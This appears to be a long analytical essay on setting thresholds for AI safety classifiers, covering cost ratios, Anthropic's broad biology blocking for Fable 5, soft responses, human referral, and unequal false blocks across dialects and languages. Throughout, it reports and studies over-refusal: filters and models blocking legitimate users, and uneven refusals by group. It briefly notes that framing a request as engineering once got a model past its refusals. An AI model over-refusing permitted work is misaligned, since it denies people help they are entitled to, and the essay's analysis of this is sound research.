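
Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, answer a similar question from doctors who do not know what threshold to use. They reply that if nobody can tell whether a patient's predicted risk of 40% is high or low, nobody can use the model to make a decision.

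They also suggest a way to find the ratio without asking anyone to put a price on a life. A doctor might say she would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That corresponds to a threshold of 10% and means she considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The managers of an assistant could ask themselves how many people with legitimate questions they would turn away to stop one harmful message.

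Their answers will differ, and net benefit is a way to compare settings anyway. The measure comes from *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006), a method for judging medical tests by their consequences. It counts the harmful cases a test catches and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them at an exchange rate set by the cost ratio:

net benefit = recall × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) / ratio

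Vickers and colleagues compare it to the profit of a wine importer who earns dollars and spends euros, and must convert one into the other before subtracting. It is measured in harmful cases caught, and the table gives it per million messages for the running example.

| Ratio | No filter | Moderate | Strict | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 200 | −1,524 | −99,450 |
| 50 | 0 | 360 | 75 | −19,490 |
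| 100 | 0 | 380 | 275 | −9,495 |
| 240 | 0 | 392 | 392 | −3,665 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 398 | 455 | −500 |

At a ratio of 100, the moderate setting is worth as much as a filter that caught 380 harmful messages and blocked nobody by mistake. At a ratio of 10, the strict setting is much worse than no filter.

If the managers' answers range from 20 to 200, they can choose the moderate setting without settling their disagreement, because it is best across the whole range. If their answers range from 100 to 1,000, they have to decide whether the figure is above or below 240. The calculation treats all false blocks as equally harmful, so a service whose users have very different needs should do it separately for each type of question, such as those about medicines and those about appointments.

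When a service can't settle on even a range, it can limit the rate of false positives and use the strictest setting that stays within the limit. A limit of one false block per 200 legitimate messages would permit the moderate setting and rule out the strict one. People who can't agree on how bad a miss is may still agree on how many customers they are willing to turn away. The rate is also fairly easy to measure because legitimate messages are plentiful, and statistical methods can guarantee under certain conditions that a threshold stays within the limit.

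A false-alarm budget also implies a cost ratio, but leaves it unstated. Choosing 1% because it sounds small allows about 10,000 false blocks per million messages, even on a service where there is almost no harm to catch. A budget is sensible when people could not otherwise reach a decision, provided someone checks how many more false blocks each extra catch brings at the resulting threshold.

### The strongest case for strictness

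Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, is a case where a very strict setting can make sense. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when the model launched in June, it automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate many legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else.

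The cost rule supports this decision if Anthropic's assessment is right. If a miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, it may be millions of times as bad as diverting a homework question. The threshold then falls below one in a million, and a great many ordinary biology questions are above it. The blocks can also prevent real harm, because the help is supposedly not available elsewhere. A low score is less reassuring here than usual, since skilled attackers disguise their requests as ordinary research. Much ordinary research also looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom.

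Anthropic also had to choose between releasing the model with a broad classifier and waiting for a more precise one. It estimates that waiting would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In its tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and helps healthcare professionals more with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research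 and drug development. Anthropic also still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

In the announcement, Anthropic does not report how many harmful requests either version of the classifier missed. It says only that it checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% is a reduction in all biology fallbacks, including any that were correct, and Anthropic gives no absolute numbers. Misses could plausibly have barely risen, since a classifier that has learned the difference can easily tell questions about lab results from weapons work. But nobody outside the company can calculate the break-even ratio for the change, or check that an attacker who poses as a doctor does no better than before.

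In the meantime, the over-blocking hurt users with ordinary questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that it became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Few health, benefits or finance services can make the same case. A benefits office's assistant is unlikely to give anyone a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere, and the office cannot retrain its vendor's classifier two months later. Anthropic's classifier also had a much milder effect than most filters, since a user whose question about a blood test was wrongly flagged still got an answer.

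### What happens to the break-even ratio when a flag does less

Both costs in the rule depend on what the system does after a flag. A milder response costs a wrongly flagged person less, but may also prevent less harm. For any response,

break-even ratio = false flags per extra catch × (its cost compared with a block / the share of harm it prevents compared with a block)

Suppose that a soft response burdens a legitimate user one-fiftieth as much as a block and prevents half as much harm. Both figures are invented. Applying it to the messages that score between the moderate and strict thresholds gives a break-even ratio of 240 × (1/50) / (1/2), or about 10. Many people who would reject a ratio of 240 would accept a ratio of 10.

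The soft response also makes blocking harder to justify. There are now three options for the 18,066 messages between the two thresholds, and the table gives the harm from each, measured in false blocks.

| Ratio | Answer normally | Soft response | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 375 | 547 | 17,991 | Answer normally |
| 100 | 7,500 | 4,110 | 17,991 | Soft response |
| 300 | 22,500 | 11,610 | 17,991 | Soft response |
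| 1,000 | 75,000 | 37,860 | 17,991 | Block |

If a miss is 300 times as bad as a false block, blocking these messages is better than answering normally, but the soft response is better than both. Blocking is the best choice only if a miss is at least 470 times as bad. So a service with a good soft response should flag more messages and block fewer, which requires a low threshold for the soft response and a higher one for the block.

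### Soft responses and what they can prevent

The mildest option is to answer the question and show crisis information beside the answer. A person who doesn't need the information loses a moment's attention. This option makes sense for self-harm, where the person at risk is reading the screen, but is useless against a fraudster. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots usually recommend outside help anyway, so it may add little even for self-harm. It is also only as safe as the model's answer, which the user still sees.

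A fallback sends the blocked request to a different model. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic's explanation of how this worked when Fable 5 launched. By default, the system reran the blocked request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, told the user about the switch and labelled the reply with the name of the model that produced it. The conversation then stayed on Opus until the user switched back, so one false flag could lower the quality of every answer until then.

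How much harm a fallback prevents depends on what the weaker model cannot do. It works well against requests for help with biological weapons if only the strongest model could provide that help. It would do much less to protect someone who asks how many tablets would be fatal, because a far weaker model may also be able to answer. A health service that wants a fallback for self-harm would need a more restricted model, such as one that answers only from approved leaflets.

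*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completion training, which builds the milder response into the model. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave full technical instructions for igniting a fireworks compound when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

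With safe completions, the model learns three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without the details that would help someone do harm. When it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is their product, so a dangerous reply gets no reward and a needless refusal gets little. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether a prompt resembled a request for instructions to whether the reply would make the harmful act materially easier.

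Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training in two otherwise identical versions of a model, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. With the new training, replies were safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when it was plainly harmless or malicious. Replies were also more helpful, and the remaining failures were less severe. The researchers saw similar patterns between o3 and GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways.

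OpenAI ran the study itself. The prompts covered illegal activity, sexual content, hate and private data, so the study offers little direct evidence about medical questions or self-harm. Still, it weakens the case for a strict input filter in front of such a model. The model could answer a question about a double dose with warning signs and a poison helpline, without stating a lethal quantity, but not if the input filter blocks the question first. A service can avoid this by blocking only the clearest cases at the input and relying more on an output classifier to check the model's answers.

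### Referring the uncertain cases

A system can also leave uncertain cases undecided, which is now called the reject option. It answers messages that are very probably legitimate, blocks those that are very probably harmful and refers the rest to a person. C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a machine should use this option.

Suppose the cost ratio is 100, a referral costs a tenth as much as a false block, including the user's wait, and the reviewer always decides correctly. Expected cost is then lowest if the filter answers messages with a probability of harm below 0.1%, blocks those above 90%, and refers the rest. Without referral, it would block everything above 1%. At the running example's base rate, hardly any message would reach 90%, so human reviewers would make almost all the decisions to block.

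Referral works if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Na found this was true of ResponseGuard. When it referred the half of cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the other half was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% for all cases. Deployers who see only a verdict, with no score, can train a second model to estimate how likely each verdict is to be right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several pairings of a classifier with such a model and sorted the verdicts into five equal groups by the estimate. In every pairing, verdicts with higher estimates tended to be right more often, so a service with few reviewers could have them check the lowest group first.

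The reviewer can be another model. *SafeLens* (2026) uses a fast classifier to screen videos and a slower one when the first is less than 90% confident. The fast one classified 67.4% of the cases alone, with 94.9% accuracy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which evaluates the text.

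Human reviewers can handle cases that neither model can, but few services have enough reviewers. In the running example, sending only the messages between the moderate and strict thresholds to a person would require 18,066 reviews per million messages. At two minutes each, that is about 600 hours of work, or eight hours for each of the 75 harmful messages found. Reviewers who see 240 legitimate messages for every harmful one may also start to miss the harmful ones. The wait is also part of the harm a flag causes. A handoff helps a person in distress if a trained member of staff joins the conversation within a minute, but it may be no better than a block if it puts them in a telephone queue like Missouri's.

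The number of referrals is also hard to predict. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small safety classifier on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions. They gave one version extra training to make its confidence match its reliability, with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For each version, they used development data to choose a confidence threshold at which the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases itself and refer the rest. They then applied the same thresholds to three new benchmarks with unfamiliar agent logs and safety policies.

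| Benchmark | Referred, without the extra training | Referred, with it |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 66% | 27% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 58% | 22% |
| DynaBench | 59% | 24% |

A service that had hired enough reviewers for a fifth of its cases would have needed about three times as many with the first version. The second version sent close to the planned fifth to reviewers but made more mistakes on the cases it decided itself. On ATBench, its F1 on those cases was 75, compared with 87.5 for the first version, which decided only the easiest cases. These benchmarks differ from the development data more than a bank's customer questions differ from one month to the next, but giving the bank's assistant access to customers' files would be a change of this kind.

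Pham and colleagues warn against relying on their classifier alone in healthcare or finance, and recommend human oversight and a way to appeal. Before a service starts referring messages to reviewers, it also needs to decide what happens to the messages they don't have time to read. If the system blocks those messages, the higher ratio needed to justify a block applies to them again.

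## Error rates across dialects, languages and groups

The fifth premise in the case for the strictest setting, that errors fall evenly, doesn't follow from applying the same threshold to everyone. The classifier has no field for the writer's race, age or income, but people's spelling, grammar and vocabulary vary with where they grew up and whom they talk to, so the text carries some of that information. If a classifier gives higher scores to harmless messages in one dialect, a single threshold will produce more false blocks for the people who write in it.

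### How classifiers came to flag African American English

The problem became well known in 2019, when two teams tested classifiers that detect offensive tweets. Those classifiers were simpler than the ones that now screen assistants and covered only abuse and hate, but developers still train classifiers on human labels in much the same way.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They compared errors on African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak, with errors on English more typical of white users. The first classifier marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in the English more typical of white users. The second marked 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively,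 as abusive.

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%), probably because the people who labelled the collection had called most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually matched their labels.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on samples of tweets from two groups. The samples came from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language matched that of Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by users whose language matched that of white neighbourhoods. One classifier marked 17.3% of the first group's tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the second's. In nine of eleven comparisons, the first group's tweets received the negative label significantly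 more often. Nobody had checked what the tweets said, so these figures show how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong, and part of the difference could reflect real differences in content. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, most of the differences shrank but did not disappear.

Some of the bias comes from the people who label the training data. They usually see a tweet with no information about who wrote it or to whom, so a greeting between friends can look like an insult. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking paid workers, three quarters of them white, whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. The share of "yes" answers was 42.5% with no context, 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and 30.1% when the instructions asked workers to consider the writer's likely race.

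The way researchers choose tweets adds to the problem. Abuse is rare, so they often search for words from lists of hateful terms, and those words become strongly associated with the "offensive" label. Some of these words are ordinary vocabulary in one group and uncommon in another. In 2019, Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second as harmless.

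Newer systems still misjudge how communities use slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3, along with four general-purpose language models and Perspective, which is being retired. The test used 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled the posts as derogatory or as reclaimed, meaning that the group uses the word among its own members with pride or affection. None of the systems reliably agreed with these labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Slurs are an extreme case, and people will rarely use them when asking about, for example, a prescription.

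### Dialect and current filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested classifiers directly in *Not Safe for All*, though on image requests rather than questions to an assistant. They took 2,400 harmless image descriptions and 2,216 harmful ones in standard American English, had a language model rewrite each in five dialects, and ran all the versions through three text filters. Two of these, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, are open filters for image generators. The third, OpenAI's moderation service, also screens ordinary text.

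| Variety of English | NSFW-T, false positive rate | LatentGuard, false positive rate | OpenAI moderation, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T scored a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on the sheets at 0.07 in standard English and at 0.69, above the 0.5 threshold, in African American English.

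The table also shows that it would be hard to guess which users a filter will wrongly flag most often. Jamaican English is further from standard English than Indian English, yet NSFW-T flagged it only half as often as standard English, while LatentGuard flagged it more often. NSFW-T was also not reacting to unfamiliar text in general. Its false positive rate hardly changed when Kim and colleagues added enough random typing errors to the standard descriptions to alter them as much as the dialects did, according to a measure of similarity.

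OpenAI's service had almost no false positives in any dialect, but this is only partly reassuring. It flagged about five of the 2,400 harmless descriptions in standard English, too few for the test to detect a modest disparity between dialects. Descriptions of bedrooms and skateboards are also much easier to recognise as harmless than questions about overdoses.

Missing training data can produce such gaps even when the people labeling the data aren't prejudiced. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier only on standard English. Its accuracy averaged 95.0%, but fell to 68.2% for the combination of dialect and harmfulness on which it did worst. Including a small share of dialect text in the training set removed most of the gap.

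No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect versions, and researchers disagree about how this affects the results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificial dialect text understates the effects of real dialect. Its own test paired 17,479 real tweets with machine-made standard versions. Six language models gave the two versions different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Although the test measured sentiment rather than safety, a classifier that mislabels a writer's mood may also misjudge the danger.

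*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that in a popular dataset pairing real tweets with standard English translations, the translators' instructions also led them to change vocabulary and formality. A classifier that scored the two versions differently might therefore be responding to swearing or slang rather than dialect. A blocked user is affected the same way in either case, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the classifier.

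### Refusals and answers from the model itself

Equal error rates in the filter would not be enough to make a service even-handed, because the model behind the filter can also treat people differently. There are more studies of models than of filters, and the findings on models are mixed.

Some of the differences may begin in training. Reward models score a language model's draft replies, and developers use the scores to teach it which replies to prefer, including when to refuse. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 reward models 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, in mainstream English and in a rule-based translation into African American English. On average, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often in African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

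All 17 models also scored mainstream text higher than its machine translations into African American English. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, only six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, and nine scored African American English higher. The loss of accuracy is therefore better evidence of a problem than the lower scores for the dialect, though it too rests on machine-translated text. Neither result measures how often a finished assistant refuses requests.

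In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) measured refusals and tried to separate the effect of how users write from the effect of what they say about themselves. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Only Google's Gemma 3 refused any requests. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. When the instruction was written in dialect, the predicted refusal rate was close to zero.

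Most of the fall in evasive replies, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak", seems to have come from leaving out the user's biography. There were 630 evasive replies when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instructions were in African American English, and 95 when they were in standard English with no stated identity. The dialect itself therefore slightly increased evasions. Nearly 98% of the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than outright refusals. The finding about stated identity is more useful to a health or benefits service than the finding about dialect, because users of these services often have good reason to mention their ethnicity, age or nationality.

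Tests for bias can miss refusals that are more frequent for one group than another. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 items that involved North Koreans and 20 of 60 that involved Americans, while two other models refused none. The seven standard bias measures examine what a reply says, and the usual procedure removed the refusals before scoring.

A model can also answer people differently without refusing any of them. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same factual questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. Two open models then answered the questions, which covered medical symptoms, legal rights, salaries and eligibility for American benefits. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they qualified for a benefit than to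 tell men, even though the question gave all the relevant facts and gender was irrelevant to eligibility.

The average effect was small. In the charts for gender and ethnicity, yes-or-no answers shift by around a tenth of a log-odds unit or less, which is at most two or three percentage points when the model is evenly divided. Individual questions were more sensitive, and in some fields more than half of them got significantly different answers for women and men or for Black and white users. Some users may have stated their gender or ethnicity earlier in the conversation, so writing style may not explain the whole effect. Both models were more likely to advise most non-white groups to see a doctor than white users with the same symptoms, so the differences did not always disadvantage minorities. An output classifier would be unlikely to catch any of these differences, because a wrong "no"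 about a benefit does not look harmful.

### Languages other than English

Developers test classifiers in other languages more often than in dialects of English. In these tests, classifiers usually work best in English, but whether they err towards blocking or towards missing harm depends on the product.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, built about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages, including Amharic and isiZulu. For each local scenario they generated two harmless and two harmful requests, and native speakers checked the labels and translations. Nearly half of the safety classifiers had an F1 of 53.1% or less, averaged over the two classes, when random guessing would score about 50%. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other classifiers mostly flagged harmless requests. An office serving Hausa or Amharic speakers would therefore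 get too little protection from one product and too many false blocks from another, even if both products' settings looked reasonable in English.

Large commercial language models made far fewer errors of both kinds on the same task. Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help because they wrote the language badly, not because they had detected a danger. An automated test might record a garbled reply as a careful refusal. A garbled reply would help a person who needed an answer no more than a false block would.

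Other tests mainly measure misses. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that three existing classifiers caught fewer harmful prompts in nine Southeast Asian languages than in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another test on African languages, also found that classifiers scored highest in English, and warns that English results give a "deceptive ceiling" for performance elsewhere. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examines the models themselves. It found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that results varied by type of harm.

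Evidence on false blocks is more mixed. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request to an AI agent. Some mid-sized open classifiers then blocked up to 5 percentage points more harmless actions, while the leading commercial models shifted by about a point at most. *PowerBench* (2026) cites research that found no clear difference between English and African languages in refusals of harmless prompts. English speakers can also be at a disadvantage. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused neutral prompts 169 times in English and never in Swahili, and it refused 17.8% of the English prompts that contained the phrase "Black person". Google's Gemini refused none in either language.

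These benchmarks treat each language as uniform. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 language settings with 51,000 examples, but its only regional variety is Canadian French. Few current tests compare the false positive rates of text classifiers across dialects, and none seems to use questions about health, benefits or money. Mozilla AI has come closer than most. Its *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* reports that classifiers scored English and Farsi replies differently under the same rules in a humanitarian setting, and its *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes tests for financial uses in Farsi and Spanish, with results still to come.

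There is even less evidence on people who write English as a second language, although they are a large share of the users of many public services. The nearest evidence comes from AI-text detectors. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds to resemble non-native writing. The share that the detectors wrongly called AI-generated rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. These figures don't carry over to safety classifiers, which don't look for predictable wording as those detectors do, but the experiment shows that a limited vocabulary alone can cause a false alarm.

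A deployer can at least ask the vendor for the false positive and miss rates in each language its users write in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open safety classifier, reports both by language and warns that good results in English cannot certify a classifier for other languages.

### Blocked more and protected less

A classifier that handles a group's language badly may also miss more of the harm that affects that group. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of harmful image descriptions in standard English but 25.4% in Jamaican English. In a smaller test, its recall was 31.9% in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. In one of Mire and colleagues' examples, a user asked for their partner's phone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in mainstream English, but scored a reply that gave the PIN higher when the request was in African American English.

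The most worrying evidence for health services comes from a 2024 *PNAS* study by Rai and colleagues, which reported that language markers of depression worked poorly for Black Americans. The study did not test a safety classifier, but a self-harm classifier that relies on similar markers could miss distress in Black users that it would detect in white users. Lowering the threshold for flagging messages would help only if the missed messages still scored somewhat higher than ordinary ones.

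The same person could face both false alarms and missed detections in one service. A filter for hateful or abusive language might wrongly block a Black user's complaint about a frozen account, while the self-harm filter fails to detect that user's despair. No published test appears to have measured both errors on the same users in an assistant of this kind.

### How strictness changes the gap

Suppose two groups send harmless messages to an assistant. The classifier's scores for each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation higher. The same threshold applies to both groups.

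| Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.87% | 0.7 points | 4.3 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.4 points | 3.4 |
| 2% | 6.0% | 4.0 points | 3.0 |
| 10% | 21.7% | 11.7 points | 2.2 |

As the setting becomes stricter, the gap between the two groups' block rates grows, but the ratio between them falls. The ratio is high at a lenient setting because hardly anyone in group A is blocked, and people in group B are still much better off there than at a strict setting. Someone defending the strictest setting could therefore mistakenly cite the falling ratio as evidence that it treats the groups more equally. Comparing the shares of messages that get through shows the opposite trend. When the threshold flags 1% of group A, group B's chance of getting a message through is 98% of group A's, and when it flags 10%, this falls to 87%.

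The first and third rows match the running example's moderate and strict settings if group A has the false positive rates given there. Moving from the moderate to the strict setting then adds 180 false blocks per 10,000 legitimate messages from group A and about 510 per 10,000 from group B. Again assuming independent errors, someone who sends 20 legitimate messages at the 1% setting has an 18% chance of at least one false block in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

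Half a standard deviation is a realistic difference. If NSFW-T's scores were normally distributed, the rise in its false positive rate from 15.6% to 32.4% for African American English would correspond to a shift of 0.55 standard deviations. An equal shift in the scores of harmful text would raise recall from 71.6% to about 87%, close to the measured 88.1%. So writers of African American English in effect faced a stricter threshold than everyone else. For Chicano English, the false positive rate nearly tripled but recall rose by only 4.5 points, because the filter was worse at telling harmful text from harmless text in that dialect.

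Real scores rarely follow the smooth distributions assumed here. If nearly all of a classifier's scores are close to 0 or 1, as with the reasoning model that Na tested, moving the threshold would hardly change the gap. Under the assumed distributions, the gap would keep growing until the filter flagged about 40% of group A's legitimate messages, far more than any service could tolerate.

A stricter threshold has the opposite effect on missed harmful messages, because it narrows the gap in recall between groups. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of group A's legitimate messages and catches 80% of its harmful ones, and group B's harmful messages score half a standard deviation lower than group A's, with the same spread. Recall for group B is then only 63%. Lowering the threshold until it flags 10% of group A's legitimate messages raises recall to 97% for group A and 92% for group B. Group B would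 get nearly as much protection as group A, but the classifier would block more than a fifth of group B's legitimate messages.

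## What equal treatment would require of a threshold

Whether a threshold treats people equally depends on which of its rates should be the same for everyone. Lowering a threshold widens the gap between two groups' false blocks but narrows the gap in how much of each group's harmful content the filter catches, so people who want a stricter filter and people who want a more lenient one can both appeal to equality. Researchers have mostly argued about three rates, and a filter usually can't equalise them all.

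### Three rates to equalise

Equal false positive rates require the filter to flag the same share of legitimate messages from every group. This protects people with ordinary needs. The man who took his tablets twice should have the same chance of an answer whatever dialect he writes in.

Equal recall means the filter flags the same share of harmful messages from every group. For self-harm, flagging protects the writers, because a missed message may come from someone who needed help. For fraud, it protects the victims, who may belong to a different group from the writer, so equal recall across writers' dialects does little to equalize protection among victims.

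Equal precision requires the same share of each group's flags to be correct. This protects people when a flag has later consequences. For example, if a bank treats flags as grounds for suspicion, a flag is equally good evidence against a customer from either group. Equal precision does little for someone whose message the filter blocks, because they get no answer regardless of how many other flags were correct.

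Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the combination of equal recall and equal false positive rates "equalized odds". They also define a weaker standard, "equal opportunity", which applies only to people who merit the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. For a filter, the favourable outcome is getting through, and people with legitimate messages merit it, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. This is the most important of the three demands when a flag leads to a refusal.

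### What different base rates rule out

The formula for precision ties all three rates to the base rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes the relationship in a form equivalent to this:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the precision and TPR is the recall. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

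Suppose precision is 20% and recall is 80% in both groups, and that 1% of group A's messages and 2% of group B's are harmful. The false positive rate is 0.01/0.99 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% for group A and 0.02/0.98 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.8 = 6.5% for group B.

| Per 10,000 messages | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Legitimate | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 320 | 640 |
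| False positive rate | 3.2% | 6.5% |

At equal precision, group B has twice as many false flags as group A because it has twice as many correct ones. Group B also has slightly fewer legitimate messages, so its false positive rate is slightly more than double group A's. If the filter instead kept group B's false positive rate at 3.2%, with the same recall, group B's precision would be 34%. Equalising precision would then mean blocking more of group B's legitimate messages until its flags were as unreliable as group A's.

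The same conflict led to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both were right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal recall, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018), which also analyses COMPAS, found that thresholds chosen to equalise precision were more lenient towards white defendants.

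When harm is rare and precision and recall are equal across two groups, the ratio between the groups' false positive rates is almost the same as the ratio between their base rates. The number of people affected still depends on the setting. Suppose the health service in the running example has a second group of users with a base rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.05% for the first. Equal precision and recall would require false positive rates of 0.2% for the first group and 0.4% for the second at the moderate setting, and 2% and 4% at the strict one, so the gap would grow from 0.2 to 2 percentage points.

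Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- scores are calibrated within each group;
- legitimate cases have the same average score in each group;
- harmful cases have the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every case perfectly. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those exceptions. This is true however the scores are produced, including by human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

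The approximate version is less restrictive than it sounds when harm is very rare, because base rates of 0.05% and 0.1% are nearly equal in absolute terms. A classifier that gave every message a score of 0.00075 would come very close to meeting all three conditions, even though it couldn't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues propose a way to equalise error rates between groups without retraining the classifier. A developer takes a labelled sample that records each message's score, whether it was harmful and which group its writer belongs to, then finds the threshold for each group that produces the desired error rate. After that, the system needs only the message's score and the writer's group.

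How well this works depends on why the scores differ. The table below assumes, as in the earlier example, that scores follow normal distributions and that group B's legitimate messages score half a standard deviation higher than group A's. In its last two columns, group B's harmful messages score half a standard deviation higher than group A's in one and half a standard deviation lower in the other.

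| Arrangement | False positive rate, A and B | Recall, A and B, if B's harmful messages score higher | Recall, A and B, if they score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.0% and 3.4% | 80% and 91% | 80% and 63% |
| Separate thresholds | 1.0% and 1.0% | 80% and 80% | 80% and 44% |
| One threshold that keeps both groups at or below 1% | 0.24% and 1.0% | 63% and 80% | 63% and 44% |

If the classifier adds a constant to the score of every message from group B, setting a separate threshold for each group corrects the error completely. If it is worse at telling harmful messages from legitimate ones in group B, equal false positive rates leave most of group B's harmful messages undetected. Equalising recall as well would then mean deliberately making the filter worse for group A, for example by ignoring a random share of the flags on group A's messages.

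An assistant rarely knows which group a user belongs to. A benefits office may have a claimant's ethnicity on file, but many people ask questions without logging in. The office could infer the group from dialect, but that would mean guessing the race of everyone who asked about a payment, which many people would find more offensive than an occasional false block. Attackers could also imitate whichever dialect had the more lenient threshold.

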